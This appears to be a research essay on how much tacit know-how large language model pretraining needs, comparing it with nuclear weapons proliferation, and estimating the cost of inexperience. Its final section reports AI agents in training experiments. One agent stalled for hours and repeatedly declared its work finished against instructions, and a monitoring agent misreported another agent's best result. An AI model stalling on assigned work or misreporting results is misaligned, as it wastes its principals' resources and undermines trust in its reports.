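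Livermore later ran an experiment on this question. In the mid-1960s, the laboratory hired three new physics PhDs with little or no experience of nuclear physics and asked them to design a bomb from public information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Recently declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025) confirm that they had a credible design within three years. But they only had to produce a design, and most of the tacit knowledge MacKenzie describes was in making the parts.

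All of this fits Dennis's conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

### Does the comparison hold for software?

In one respect, a training program is a much better document than a circuit diagram, because it has to include every step the computer carries out. The diagram left out the length of the wire, but anyone who copies a program also copies choices its author made without noticing. Computer files count as explicit knowledge under the definition Spinardi and MacKenzie use, which is quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

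Weapons designers also had software, which they used to simulate explosions. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, mention programs of up to a million lines, and designers who insisted that these did not replace human judgement. A simulation only approximates a bomb, whereas a training program is the actual apparatus, so a newcomer who downloads one has the same apparatus as the people who wrote it, except for the machines.

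A newcomer can also check the copy in small steps, whereas a TEA laser either worked or didn't. The team at Argonne maintains a modified version of torchtitan, a public training program, and merged 46 updates from the original in seven weeks. After each one, it runs the same 50 training steps and requires the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use to match the earlier values exactly. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) report that when they moved their 2-billion-parameter model to torchtitan from older software, the two losses differed by about 0.02 after the same number of tokens, which is no more than two runs of the same program might differ.

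A newcomer can still run into trouble with the machines themselves. Torchtitan has a setting that should abort a job when communication between processors gets stuck. On Argonne's Intel processors, the communication software ignores this setting without warning, so a stuck job could hold its machines until its allotted time ran out. Someone who copied a working configuration from a different kind of cluster would have had no reason to suspect this.

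Buying or downloading better tools removes some of the need for skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. In MacKenzie's contrasting example, Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its weapons programme but still had no final design in 1991, which inspectors blamed on a lack of skilled people. Skill was not the only thing missing, though, because Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor ten years earlier and other countries had intercepted some of the equipment.

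Automatic restart software is closer to the PCR machine, because a team can use it without knowing how its developers learned to recognise a hung job. The team still has to set the software up, and people have to step in when restarting can't fix a failure, as Lablup found with its expired GPU licences.

### What would a reader be spared?

A newcomer in 2026 has far more to read than Meta's OPT team did in 2021. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* describes how its engineers trained SmolLM3 and what went wrong. *ML Engineering*, a free online book by Stas Bekman, collects public training logbooks and practical advice. Marin publishes its logs while its models train. *K2-Horizon* comes with logs from 58 training runs, 380 checkpoints and 17 code repositories, including the full training program.

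Some of these accounts would help a reader avoid a specific, expensive mistake. At Argonne, one model trained for more than 17,000 steps with a reasonable-looking loss curve, but its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, stayed at about 27%, hardly better than guessing. This happened because a setting made the software keep its main copy of the weights in BF16 instead of the more precise FP32.

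The scale factors in the model's normalization layers started at 1. The nearest BF16 numbers to 1 are about 0.996 and 1.008, and a typical update was 0.000016, so every updated value rounded back to 1. At step 17,400, all 25 sets of scale factors were still 1.

The damage may have been wider than Foreman and colleagues believe. They think the other weights trained normally because these start much smaller, at around 0.02, where BF16 numbers are closer together. But the gap between BF16 numbers near 0.02 is about 0.00012, so an update of 0.000016 would be rounded away there too. Only weights smaller than about 0.008, roughly three in ten, could have moved. After the team switched the main copy to FP32, a 20-billion-parameter model reached 44% on the same test within 800 steps. The BF16 version had made no progress after 2,500 steps, though it ran on half as many nodes.

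A reader of this account knows to check one setting and to run benchmark tests from early in training. Someone who hadn't read it would find the symptom hard to interpret, because low scores are normal at that stage.

Another Argonne bug made the printed loss wrong while the training itself was fine. A model that has learned nothing gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens its first loss should be near

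$$\ln(256{,}128) \approx 12.5$$

After an update in April 2026, torchtitan logged a loss of 1.07 for a model whose layers were split between two GPUs. It had left out a sum over 12 groups of GPUs, so it reported a twelfth of the true loss. A loss curve with this error has the right shape, so nobody would notice the mistake without knowing what the first value should be. A monitor with fixed thresholds, like the one K2-Horizon used, would not have gone off.

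A simpler lesson from Marin's log is to use QK-norm from the start instead of adding it after the loss begins to spike.

These records show what engineers did, such as how far they rolled back a run, more clearly than why they did it. A reader can copy the action, but it may not work on the next run, which will go wrong at a different step and for a different reason.

Frontier companies publish even less. The K2 team points out that even developers who release their models' weights rarely release the intermediate states or the decisions behind them. DeepSeek gave no spike counts to show how well its remedies for V4 worked. Outsiders know about GPT-4.5's torch.sum bug mainly from a recorded conversation. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method in its 2023 technical report on the model.

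Many such publications resemble the early laser papers. A smooth loss curve shows that a company trained its model successfully, but it doesn't help anyone else do the same. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies are holding back. The companies may know important things that nobody has published, or they may mostly have learned the same lessons as the open projects, but earlier.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

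Nobody can afford to try several learning rates on a full-size run, so teams find good settings on small models and work out how they should change with size. There is a simple reason why the learning rate has to fall as models get wider. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$. AdamW can move every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If all these changes push $y$ in the same direction, then

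$$\Delta y \approx \eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| \;\propto\; \eta\,n$$

With the same learning rate, a layer twice as wide would change its output twice as much in one step. Halving the learning rate cancels this. Since the number of parameters $N$ grows with the square of the width when the number of layers stays the same, the rule becomes

$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

The K2 team found roughly this pattern when it tried a range of learning rates on small models. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the rule to the 3.7B model's learning rate. For mixture-of-experts models, $N$ includes only the parameters that process each token.

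| Model | Active parameters, in billions | Peak learning rate used | Predicted from the 3.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 | 0.00080 | 0.00083 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 | 0.00040 | – |
| 36B, mixture-of-experts | 4.7 | 0.00040 | 0.00036 |
| 7B | 6.9 | 0.00030 | 0.00029 |
| 375B, mixture-of-experts | 23.6 | 0.00014 | 0.00016 |
| 32B | 32.2 | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |

A newcomer who knew only this one rule would have doubted the peak learning rate of 0.00012 that Meta planned for OPT-175B. Scaling up from the 66-billion-parameter OPT model gives about 0.00005, less than half that value. A more thorough method, μP, changes how the model is set up so that the best learning rate stays the same at every width, which lets a team use the value from a small model directly.

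Weight decay needs a rule too. The K2 team set it through the averaging timescale $\tau$, which it let grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N/D}$, where $D$ is the total number of training tokens. For a batch of $B$ tokens, the rule for the learning rate then gives a weight decay of

$$\lambda = \frac{B}{\eta\,\tau\,D} \;\propto\; \frac{B}{D}\cdot\sqrt N\cdot\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}} = \frac{B}{\sqrt D}$$

Because model size cancels out, models trained with the same batch size on the same number of tokens should have the same weight decay. The four K2-Horizon models that fit this description all used 0.06.

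The results of small trials aren't always so clear. The K2 team had planned a batch of 67 million tokens for its 375B model and tested the choice on three narrow models with scaled-down batches. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 3% to 5%. On text the models had not trained on, the gain was at most 1.1%, and one of the three did slightly worse. The team halved the batch for the big model, which was reasonable but took judgment because the results were mixed.

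### Loss curves that coincide

Small runs can also show what a healthy large run looks like. The loss curves of different models start and end at different heights, which makes them hard to compare. Dividing each curve by its final value removes much of the difference:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x)}{L(1)}$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of training completed and $L(x)$ is the loss at that point. Bergsma and colleagues found that these normalised curves nearly coincide across model sizes if a team scales the learning rate, weight decay and other settings together with the amount of training. The four matching K2-Horizon curves support this at production scale. Those models have 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, one is a mixture-of-experts, and each trained on 22 trillion tokens. The division forces the curves to meet at the end, but as the K2 team notes, it doesn't force them to agree earlier.

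Suppose a small model's loss is 4% above its final value halfway through training. A large model trained on the same plan should also be about 4% above its own final value at that point. If it is 8% above, something is probably wrong. An experienced engineer might sense this from having seen many runs, and a newcomer could read it off a chart. But the large model's final loss isn't known until the run ends, so the team has to predict it from smaller models. If the gap looks too large, the team can't tell from the chart whether the problem is in the run or the prediction.

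A team can also learn little from the normalised curve about how difficult the run will be. The 3.7B and 7B models followed nearly the same curve, but the team rolled back the 3.7B model once and the 7B model 43 times. Engineers who had used the smaller model as a trial run for the larger one would have expected few rollbacks.

### What small runs miss

Rankings from small trials can change as models get larger. The K2 team chose its mix of training text by predicting how each mix would score at full scale, rather than by taking the one that scored best in small trials, and this led it to a mix with more web text. Suppose one mix scores 40 on a small model and gains three points each time the model doubles in size, while another scores 36 and gains five. The second mix is ahead after three doublings. A team that compared only the small models would choose the wrong mix, and one that extrapolated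 from just a few of them could easily misjudge how fast each mix improves.

Rankings can also change with run length and batch size. In a 1,000-step trial at Argonne, Muon reached a lower loss than three other optimizers. But a real run of the 2-billion-parameter model with Muon, using batches 128 times as large, diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 22,000 steps. A short trial would also miss delayed divergence of the kind Chen and colleagues studied.

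Foreman recommends a quick test before any big run. The engineer raises the learning rate steadily over a few hundred steps until the loss diverges, then picks a rate safely below that point. The test takes little compute and catches settings that would ruin a run almost immediately, but the rate it suggests can still fail, even when the test uses the full-size model. Argonne's engineers ran it on an 80-billion-parameter model with the real batch size, and training with three optimizers still failed within 14 steps at the suggested rates. Foreman attributes the failures to the limits of BF16 in such a wide model. A long warm-up and gradient clipping helped.

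Trial runs misled Marin's engineers even more. They left out QK-norm after smooth trials that included a larger model than the one whose loss later spiked. The trials may have been too short to reveal the problem.

Other faults appear only when there are many machines. Starting a Python program means opening thousands of small files, and if 50,000 processes do this at once, a shared file system can take minutes to respond. Argonne's solution is to copy the software onto every machine first, with each machine passing it on to others. Copying took 70 seconds on eight machines and 91 seconds on 64, so someone who tested only at those sizes would expect the time to hardly grow, but it took 751 seconds on 4,096. That delay is tolerable, but small tests also failed to reveal an intolerable data-loading problem on Lablup's cluster.

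Hardware failures are also too rare in small runs for a team to practise recovering from them. At the rate Meta measured for Llama 3, 64 GPUs running for a week have about a one in five chance of any failure. A team could finish its trial run without using its recovery software, then move to 2,048 GPUs and need it about once a day.

This gap is easy to fill, because a team can kill a process, unplug a machine or corrupt a checkpoint on purpose and see whether the job recovers. Meta tested its fault-finding tool this way. Loss spikes are harder to rehearse, because a spike provoked in a small model may have a different cause from one in a large model.

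### Knowing which advice to follow

Documents work best for know-how that people kept secret or never got round to writing down. Once one team publishes it, every newcomer has it. Newcomers can learn this way about mistakes such as frozen scale factors and identical slices of a layer. Routines for spotting and replacing bad machines are also easy to pass on, because they can be turned into software. Small trial runs teach other things, such as how quickly the loss should fall or how long a restart takes. Experienced engineers know much of this but might struggle to explain it, while a newcomer can measure it directly.

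However, even capable teams can fail to use public information. The OPT team overlooked BF16, and Marin's engineers decided they didn't need QK-norm. For a newcomer with hundreds of pages of advice, much of it written for other machines and models, recognizing which few warnings apply may be harder than finding them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) quotes a passage in which the historian Joel Mokyr says that people need tacit knowledge to get reliable access to written instructions.

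A checklist helps a newcomer who can't tell which bugs are likely, as long as the checks take little time or compute. A team can compare its first loss with the logarithm of its vocabulary size, for example, without judging whether the bug this would reveal is likely. But it can't adopt every remedy that slows training or might make the model worse, so it has to judge which ones it needs.

Documents can't describe the newcomer's own cluster either. Somebody has to find out which nodes are slow, which settings the communication software ignores, and at what scale the file system fails. Experienced engineers also have to do this on new machines, but they have a better idea of where to look.

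Reading and small trial runs don't prepare people well for decisions in the middle of a large run, when the loss has jumped and nobody knows why. Veterans have an advantage here, but it is hard to say how large, since even DeepSeek's engineers didn't fully understand why their remedies for V4 worked.

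## How much compute and time does inexperience cost?

An inexperienced team can waste computing time by leaving GPUs idle after failures, launching jobs that fail before training starts, running code that is too slow, or having to throw away weeks of work because of a bug. In the worst case, it spends its whole budget without getting a usable model. Nobody has compared experienced and inexperienced teams on the same job, but published figures allow a rough estimate of these losses.

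### What idle GPUs cost

Suppose a job needs 60 fault-free days on 2,048 H100s. If each GPU does 400 trillion useful operations per second, this is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens. When only a share $e$ of the elapsed time is effective training time, the job uses

$$\frac{24\times 2{,}048\times 60}{e}\approx\frac{2.95\ \text{million}}{e}\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

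| Effective training time | Days | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.95 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 3.28 million | $9.7 million |
| 55% | 109 | 5.36 million | $15.8 million |
| Difference | 42 | 2.09 million | $6.2 million |

The price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which gives rental rates for late November. Mid-October rates in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) run from $2.74 in transactions to a median of $3.53 in advertisements, which would put the difference between $5.7 million and $7.4 million. The difference could soon be smaller, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers, although the H100's rate was still rising slightly in late November. The choice of chip matters more,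 since 2.09 million hours on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, would cost $14 million at its rate of $6.88 an hour.

The two percentages come from very different runs. Llama 3 had more than 90% effective training time, while OPT-175B's uptime in 2021–22 was close to 55%. Skilled engineers at Meta trained both models, so inexperience can't explain the whole gap. By the time of Llama 3, Meta had newer chips and much better recovery software. OPT-175B's rented machines probably mattered too, since BLOOM's engineers seem to have reached about 84% on a public supercomputer in 2022.

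### An expert without Google's systems

Yi Tay trained language models at Google before co-founding Reka, a small AI company. Tay's *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024) describes training models with that experience but without Google's tools.

Reka rented clusters from several companies, each with hundreds to thousands of GPUs. Their quality varied so much that Tay calls renting a "hardware lottery". Some had problems that a few hours of programming could solve. Others were unusable because bad cables or broken GPUs made them fail every few hours. Still others had stable machines but storage so slow that saving a checkpoint could time out. Even clusters from the same company differed widely, and Reka could rarely tell in advance how good a cluster would be. Some suppliers delivered months late, and some accidentally deleted checkpoints.

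Tay had seen little of this at Google. Somebody there once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. Tay suspects this reliability owed more to Google's hardware staff than to its chips. Outside Google, Tay struggled with everyday tools such as git and Docker, and was astonished to have to write a converter just to change how a model was divided among GPUs. Reka built its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system.

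Tay and several colleagues did bring with them a good sense of which settings would work. A big laboratory tests its choices on a series of ever larger models. Reka couldn't afford that, so it changed many things at once and relied on instinct. It needed only a few short trial runs for its 7-billion and 21-billion-parameter models, and by Tay's account Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

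A newcomer could partly make up for lacking that instinct by paying for small trial runs. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a trial with a tenth of each uses 1% of the full run's compute. In the example above, one such trial would cost about $87,000, and fifty extra trials would cost $4.3 million. The trials would still miss problems that appear only in large or long runs.

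The cost of a bad cluster depends on how fast a team recovers. If a job runs for $M$ hours between failures and each failure costs $x$ hours, then

$$e = \frac{M}{M+x}$$

The next table compares recovery times of half an hour and 4.3 hours. Half an hour is realistic for automatic restarts with spare machines ready. The 4.3 hours combines Lablup's median manual recovery time of 3.3 hours with an hour of repeated work.

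| Time between failures on 2,048 GPUs | 30 minutes lost per failure | 4.3 hours lost per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours (Llama 3's failure rate) | 98% | 85% |
| 13 hours (Lablup's failure rate) | 96% | 75% |
| 4 hours (a bad rented cluster) | 89% | 48% |

So 55% looks pessimistic for a newcomer on decent machines, who would have to lose about 20 hours at every failure to do that badly. On a bad cluster, a team that restarts by hand could easily do worse than 55%, but a team with good recovery software would still get close to 90% if it had enough healthy machines to restart on.

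### Imbue's 511 machines

In *From bare metal to a 70B model*, Imbue, another small AI company, describes setting up a cluster to train a 70-billion-parameter model, working with the cloud company Voltage Park, the manufacturer Dell and others. The cluster had 4,088 H100s in 511 machines, none of which had an operating system at the start.

About 10% of the machines failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables, dead power supplies and missing internal wires. About a quarter of the machines needed their internal cables reseated, probably because the cables had come loose while technicians worked on the GPUs. A design error at the top level of the network split it into eight separate networks. After the rewiring, almost every port overheated because gaps between the switches let hot air flow back to the front. Some ports passed 70 degrees Celsius before they carried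 any data.

Many network links also kept dropping out, but only under load. To find them, the team wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once, which crashed some switches. The team kept the ports that still worked at the end of the day and disabled the others or sent them for repair.

Imbue doesn't report how long individual repairs took, but the whole project, including training, took a few months. One test for stalled communication could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a fault. The team could train on 100 to 200 machines while repairs continued. A less capable team that paid for 2,048 H100s for a month before it could use them would spend $4.3 million, about 70% of the cost of effective training time dropping from 90% to 55%.

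Machines keep breaking after a cluster is up and running. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines break each week on new hardware, close to the 2.7% that Llama 3's failure rate implies for servers with eight GPUs. A few bad machines cause much of this, so Imbue's team built a list of reliable ones and learned to keep 10% to 20% more machines than a run needed. In the 67-day example, that reserve would add $1 million to $1.9 million to the cost, minus the value of any other work the spare machines could do.

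In the introduction to its series on the model, Imbue calls infrastructure scripts critical and "often undisclosed". It published many of its own, including most of its health checks. It could not share one script, written by Dell, that tests the speed of the connections inside each machine.

The team also explained how it diagnosed a slow run from the shape of its speed curve:

| Training speed compared with normal | Usual cause on Imbue's cluster |
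|---|---|
| Below 10% from the start | A dead network switch, or a bad connection between a GPU and its network card |
| About 30% from the start | One machine with the wrong settings for direct transfers between GPUs and the network |
| 60% to 80% from the start | Faulty network links, or CPUs running below full speed |
| Slow decline that a restart cures | Python clearing unused memory at different times on different machines |
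| Dips to 70% every 15 seconds or so | Overheating or power-supply trouble |

Engineers usually learn to recognize patterns like these through months of debugging. A newcomer can now look them up, but they are specific to one cluster. Some of Imbue's machines had voltage problems only when the GPUs, network cards, processors and disks all ran at full load at once, which typically happened only in real training.

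### What a tenant cannot repair

Much of what went wrong at Imbue had to be fixed on site. The data-centre staff rewired the network, cleaned and reseated its connectors, and dealt with the hot air. To reseat a GPU, someone had to slide a 200-pound server out of its rack and remove the cables above the cards. Dell retested some machines and supplied new firmware for faults such as disks that froze the whole computer or temperature readings that made the fans run at full speed. A team that only rents GPUs doesn't need to know how to do these jobs, but it depends on people who do.

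A tenant can remotely test every machine before a run, leave out the bad ones, and restart without them. Imbue's scripts also read the network's event log, switched off failing links and filed repair requests automatically. When a job on 48 machines failed for no clear reason, the team ran small jobs on six groups of eight machines, then on eight groups of six. Usually one group failed in each round, and the faulty machine was the one in both groups. This method takes 14 small jobs and doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the machine.

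Leaving out bad machines works only while there are spares. A run on 2,048 GPUs uses 256 machines, and at a failure rate of 3% a week, about eight would break every week. Without repairs, a 10% reserve would last a little over three weeks and a 20% reserve just under seven, after which the job would have to shrink. The reserve might last longer in practice, because the worst machines fail repeatedly and a tenant needs to remove each only once.

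Other faults take cooperation to fix. Fixing the eight-hour start-up on Lablup's cluster, for example, required changes to both the storage system and the model developer's own files. If every restart had kept taking eight hours, with a failure every 56 hours, the cluster would have spent about 12% of its time starting up. The expired GPU licences that kept repaired machines out of the job also needed more than a technical fix. The operators solved that problem by switching to licences that were not tied to particular hardware.

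Five organisations examined the same measurements from Lablup's cluster, which is far more help than most tenants get. Reka's suppliers ranged from polite to indifferent, and Tay says some sent canned replies or blamed the customer for everything. An experienced customer can at least show that a fault is in the hardware. A tenant with no named contact, or one that had to hide its identity, would presumably get even less help.

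### Failed launches and slow programs

Failed launches may cost little even when they are common. On Lablup's cluster in late 2025, only 13 of 104 sessions that people started by hand reached training. Unsuccessful automatic retries took about 35 hours in all, which Lablup says was 2.7% of training time. (Lablup calls these GPU-hours, but the percentage fits only if they are hours of the whole 480-GPU job.) At the November B200 rate of $9.52 per GPU-hour, the retries would have cost about $160,000. Repeating the work lost in 23 abnormal stops took another 22.6 hours, or about $103,000.

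A program that works but runs too slowly can waste more compute. When the engineers on the same project went from 16 machines to 60, training speed fell by 22%, and they had to change how they divided the model among the machines to recover it. They later found two mistakes in the mixture-of-experts code, mismatched number formats in the router and unnecessary padding of the data. Fixing one sped up training by 13.7%, and fixing the other sped it up by 14.5%. If the gains multiply, a team that missed both would need 30% more GPU-hours. In the 67-day example, that is about a million GPU-hours, or $2.9 million.

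Effective training time doesn't measure this loss, because the GPUs are busy and the job is making progress. A newcomer could finish a run with 95% effective training time and never learn that it should have finished three weeks sooner. Comparing the run's speed with published figures for similar models and chips would give some warning, but this team was using a new generation of chips, which had few published figures.

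### Could ten people retrain GPT-4?

In the recorded 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how many people it would now take to retrain GPT-4 from scratch. The answer was perhaps five to ten.

This could mean that the know-how has become easy to acquire. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023, and a company that could repeat it two years later with ten people must have made most of the hard problems routine. Many start-ups could also hire ten engineers. Even outsiders who know none of OpenAI's methods know that such a model is possible and roughly what it can do, which the original team had to find out.

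But Altman's question assumed that the ten people would have everything OpenAI had learned and built since. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the conversation, quotes the engineers as saying they had built many systems to tell whether a problem came from broken hardware, corrupted data, a bug in the training method or badly timed code. A newcomer without such systems has to find the cause of a crash by hand. The engineers had also reduced the risk of the real run by first doing several very large trial runs, which a small company could hardly afford.

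The same engineers found GPT-4.5 much harder. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that they could not have trained it on exactly the software they used for GPT-4, partly because the run had to span more than one cluster. They could barely keep up with the run. Early on, their status page showed an estimated run time of about two years, which became reasonable only as they fixed problems. So moving to a new scale took a lot of extra compute and time even for the world's most experienced team.

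The remark is therefore better evidence that know-how has moved into tools than that it takes little compute or time to acquire. Tay's experience supports this, because even a capable researcher had to spend months rebuilding some of Google's tools after losing access to them, though their absence did not stop Reka. Outsiders mainly need to know how much of OpenAI's tooling has a public equivalent. Restart software, health checks and complete training programs are now public, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how they compare with its own diagnostic systems. No public account describes a team with excellent tools and no experience, the opposite of Tay's case.

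### A surcharge or a barrier?

The argument for treating inexperience as an added expense is that a team could afford even a long series of mishaps. Suppose a team pays for a useless first month, runs a program that needs 30% more GPU-hours than it should, gets 55% effective training time, and restarts after 9% of the run because of a bug, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3. The job then takes about 185 days instead of 67 and costs about $27 million instead of $9.7 million, which a government or a well-funded start-up could still pay. These losses also tend to shrink with practice, so a second model should cost less.

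This total assumes that the run eventually produces a good model. The opposing case is that a newcomer may make mistakes that spoil the model and find them too late to start again. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is free of such a mistake, and $d$ the share of a run that the team completes before it notices one. If it keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, it should expect $(1-p)/p$ failures first, so the expected cost, measured in full runs, is

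$$1 + d\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Chance that an attempt is sound | Mistakes found after 10% of the run | Mistakes found at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.03 runs | 1.25 runs |
| 50% | 1.1 runs | 2 runs |
| 25% | 1.3 runs | 4 runs |
| 10% | 1.9 runs | 10 runs |

Finding mistakes early matters more here than avoiding them. Suppose a team has enough compute for two full runs, and each attempt has a 25% chance of being sound. If the team finds each mistake after 10% of a run, it can fail ten times and still have enough compute for a full run. Its chance of success is then 96%, compared with 44% if it finds mistakes only at the end of a run and so gets just two attempts.

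The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. But a team will do better after it finds and fixes a bug, and may fail the same way repeatedly if it can't find the cause. Meta's OPT team made about ten false starts before it found the bug in its tensor-parallelism code.

Most of the known ways to lose a run do less damage than the right-hand column suggests. A late divergence usually loses only the training since the last good checkpoint. A mistake that is present from the first step and doesn't show in the loss does more damage. But in the best-documented examples, SmolLM3's duplicated slices and Argonne's frozen scale factors, the developers noticed partway through that their models were doing worse than expected. Even a model with duplicated slices would still have been useful, though weaker than planned. The public evidence therefore fits the surcharge better, but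 it comes almost entirely from skilled teams that finished, and a company that ran out of money halfway would have little reason to write about it.

The same mistakes are much more dangerous to a team that can't extend its compute budget. If the team has reserved 2,048 GPUs for 90 days and gets 55% effective training time, it will complete 82% of the planned training. The model will probably still be useful if the team finishes lowering the learning rate before the reservation ends. But if the team discovers after eight weeks that it has to start again, it will have time for only 31% of the planned training.

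## Can AI agents supply the missing know-how?

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next, for hours or days at a time. A new team can get access to agents far more easily than it can hire engineers from a leading laboratory, and an AI system acting without an owner would have little else to rely on. Most of agents' work so far only partly resembles a large pretraining run. Agents have, with little help, improved the training of very small models. At OpenAI, they monitor training runs, with experts available. They have written nearly all the code for one large model, with a single researcher in charge.

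### Small models, quick results

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released in March, is about the simplest way to have an agent work on training. The agent gets a small but real training program on one GPU. It changes the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats. A person writes the instructions in plain text and doesn't have to edit the code. At 12 runs an hour, an agent can make about a hundred attempts in a night.

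Other experiments use the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. The official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to an AI agent and a person. One of those agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Argonne's engineers had a similar problem when their communication software ignored a setting for aborting stuck jobs.

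Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested AI agents on a version of the contest in which entrants can change little besides the optimizer and its settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could read other people's published entries. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers a larger test in August 2026, in which 18 models worked without internet access.

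| Experiment | Model trained | Hardware | Best result | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Simplified version of nanochat, a small public model | One GPU, five minutes per run | Faster training of nanochat | Writing the instructions |
| Prime Intellect, spring | 124 million parameters | 14,000 H200 GPU-hours over 10,000 runs | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for people | About 100 interventions |
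| Prime Intellect, August | 124 million parameters | Eight H200s per agent, for up to eight days | 2,726 steps, against 2,600 for people | Rules, a program to verify results, and a standard prompt to restart stuck agents |

The August agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record without being able to look that record up. GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in the spring, closed only 8%. Two runs of the same model could end up 54 steps apart after a day, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far larger.

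Agents did less well on NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect cites. The AI company Intology gave them about 2.7 days on eight H100s, and they recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

These experiments hardly test recovery from hardware failure. At the failure rate Meta measured for Llama 3, the chance of at least one failure in 14,000 GPU-hours is about one in four. The experiments also give feedback very quickly, since the average run in the spring experiment used as much computing as an eight-GPU server does in ten minutes.

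### Left alone for days

In the spring experiment, Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for directions, although it had been instructed to continue on its own. These stops left it idle for about 22 hours of its first session. Once, it declared the search finished, resumed, declared it finished several more times over the next few hours, and then waited two and a half hours until a person told it to continue. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

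Some other failures were errors of judgement about experiments. Codex sometimes ended runs before the learning rate had come down. The loss often drops noticeably as the learning rate falls, so a change that looks poor halfway through a run can still turn out well. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune the base learning rate first, and Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some good ideas as a result. They also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect ordered a round of pruning, Claude improved its record by about 20 steps, mostly by removing harmful components.

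A separate monitoring agent made a different kind of mistake. It reported Codex's best result as about 3,027 steps when Codex already had a valid run at about 2,950. Without being told to, the monitoring agent had counted only the runs that Codex had formally saved to the project's records. A person caught the error by looking at the data.

For the August test, the company wrote stricter rules to prevent some of these habits. Most of the models found much the same useful ideas and differed mainly in how carefully they tested those ideas. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one poor run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of its own programming errors. Meta's OPT-175B engineers had made a related mistake when they compared settings using code with a hidden bug. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments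 and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed.

Kimi K3 debugged well when it tried SOAP, an optimizer that works roughly like Adam in rotated coordinates. Its first attempt finished with a loss of 4.79, while the usual method gave about 3.31. It then built a toy problem with a known answer instead of launching more training runs. After 400 steps, SOAP still had 79% of the distance to the answer left, while plain gradient descent had less than 1%. Kimi K3 then compared the direction of SOAP's updates with the gradient and found them almost perpendicular.

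The fault was in the running average of squared gradients. Whenever the coordinates rotated, the program rotated this average as if it held ordinary gradients, which doesn't work for squares. Rebuilding the average after each rotation brought the updates much closer to the gradient's direction and lowered the training loss to 3.57. That was still worse than 3.31, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP, this time for a sound reason. A good engineer would have approached the problem in much the same way.

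The agents also picked up unwritten know-how by taking measurements, though each one took only minutes. Prime Intellect gave them a slightly exaggerated estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured this variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the rankings. In 42 runs it also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same random seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could detect smaller improvements by comparing two recipes on one seed.

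### Monitoring and troubleshooting at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents work beside people who train frontier models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that they succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Across all kinds of work, in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

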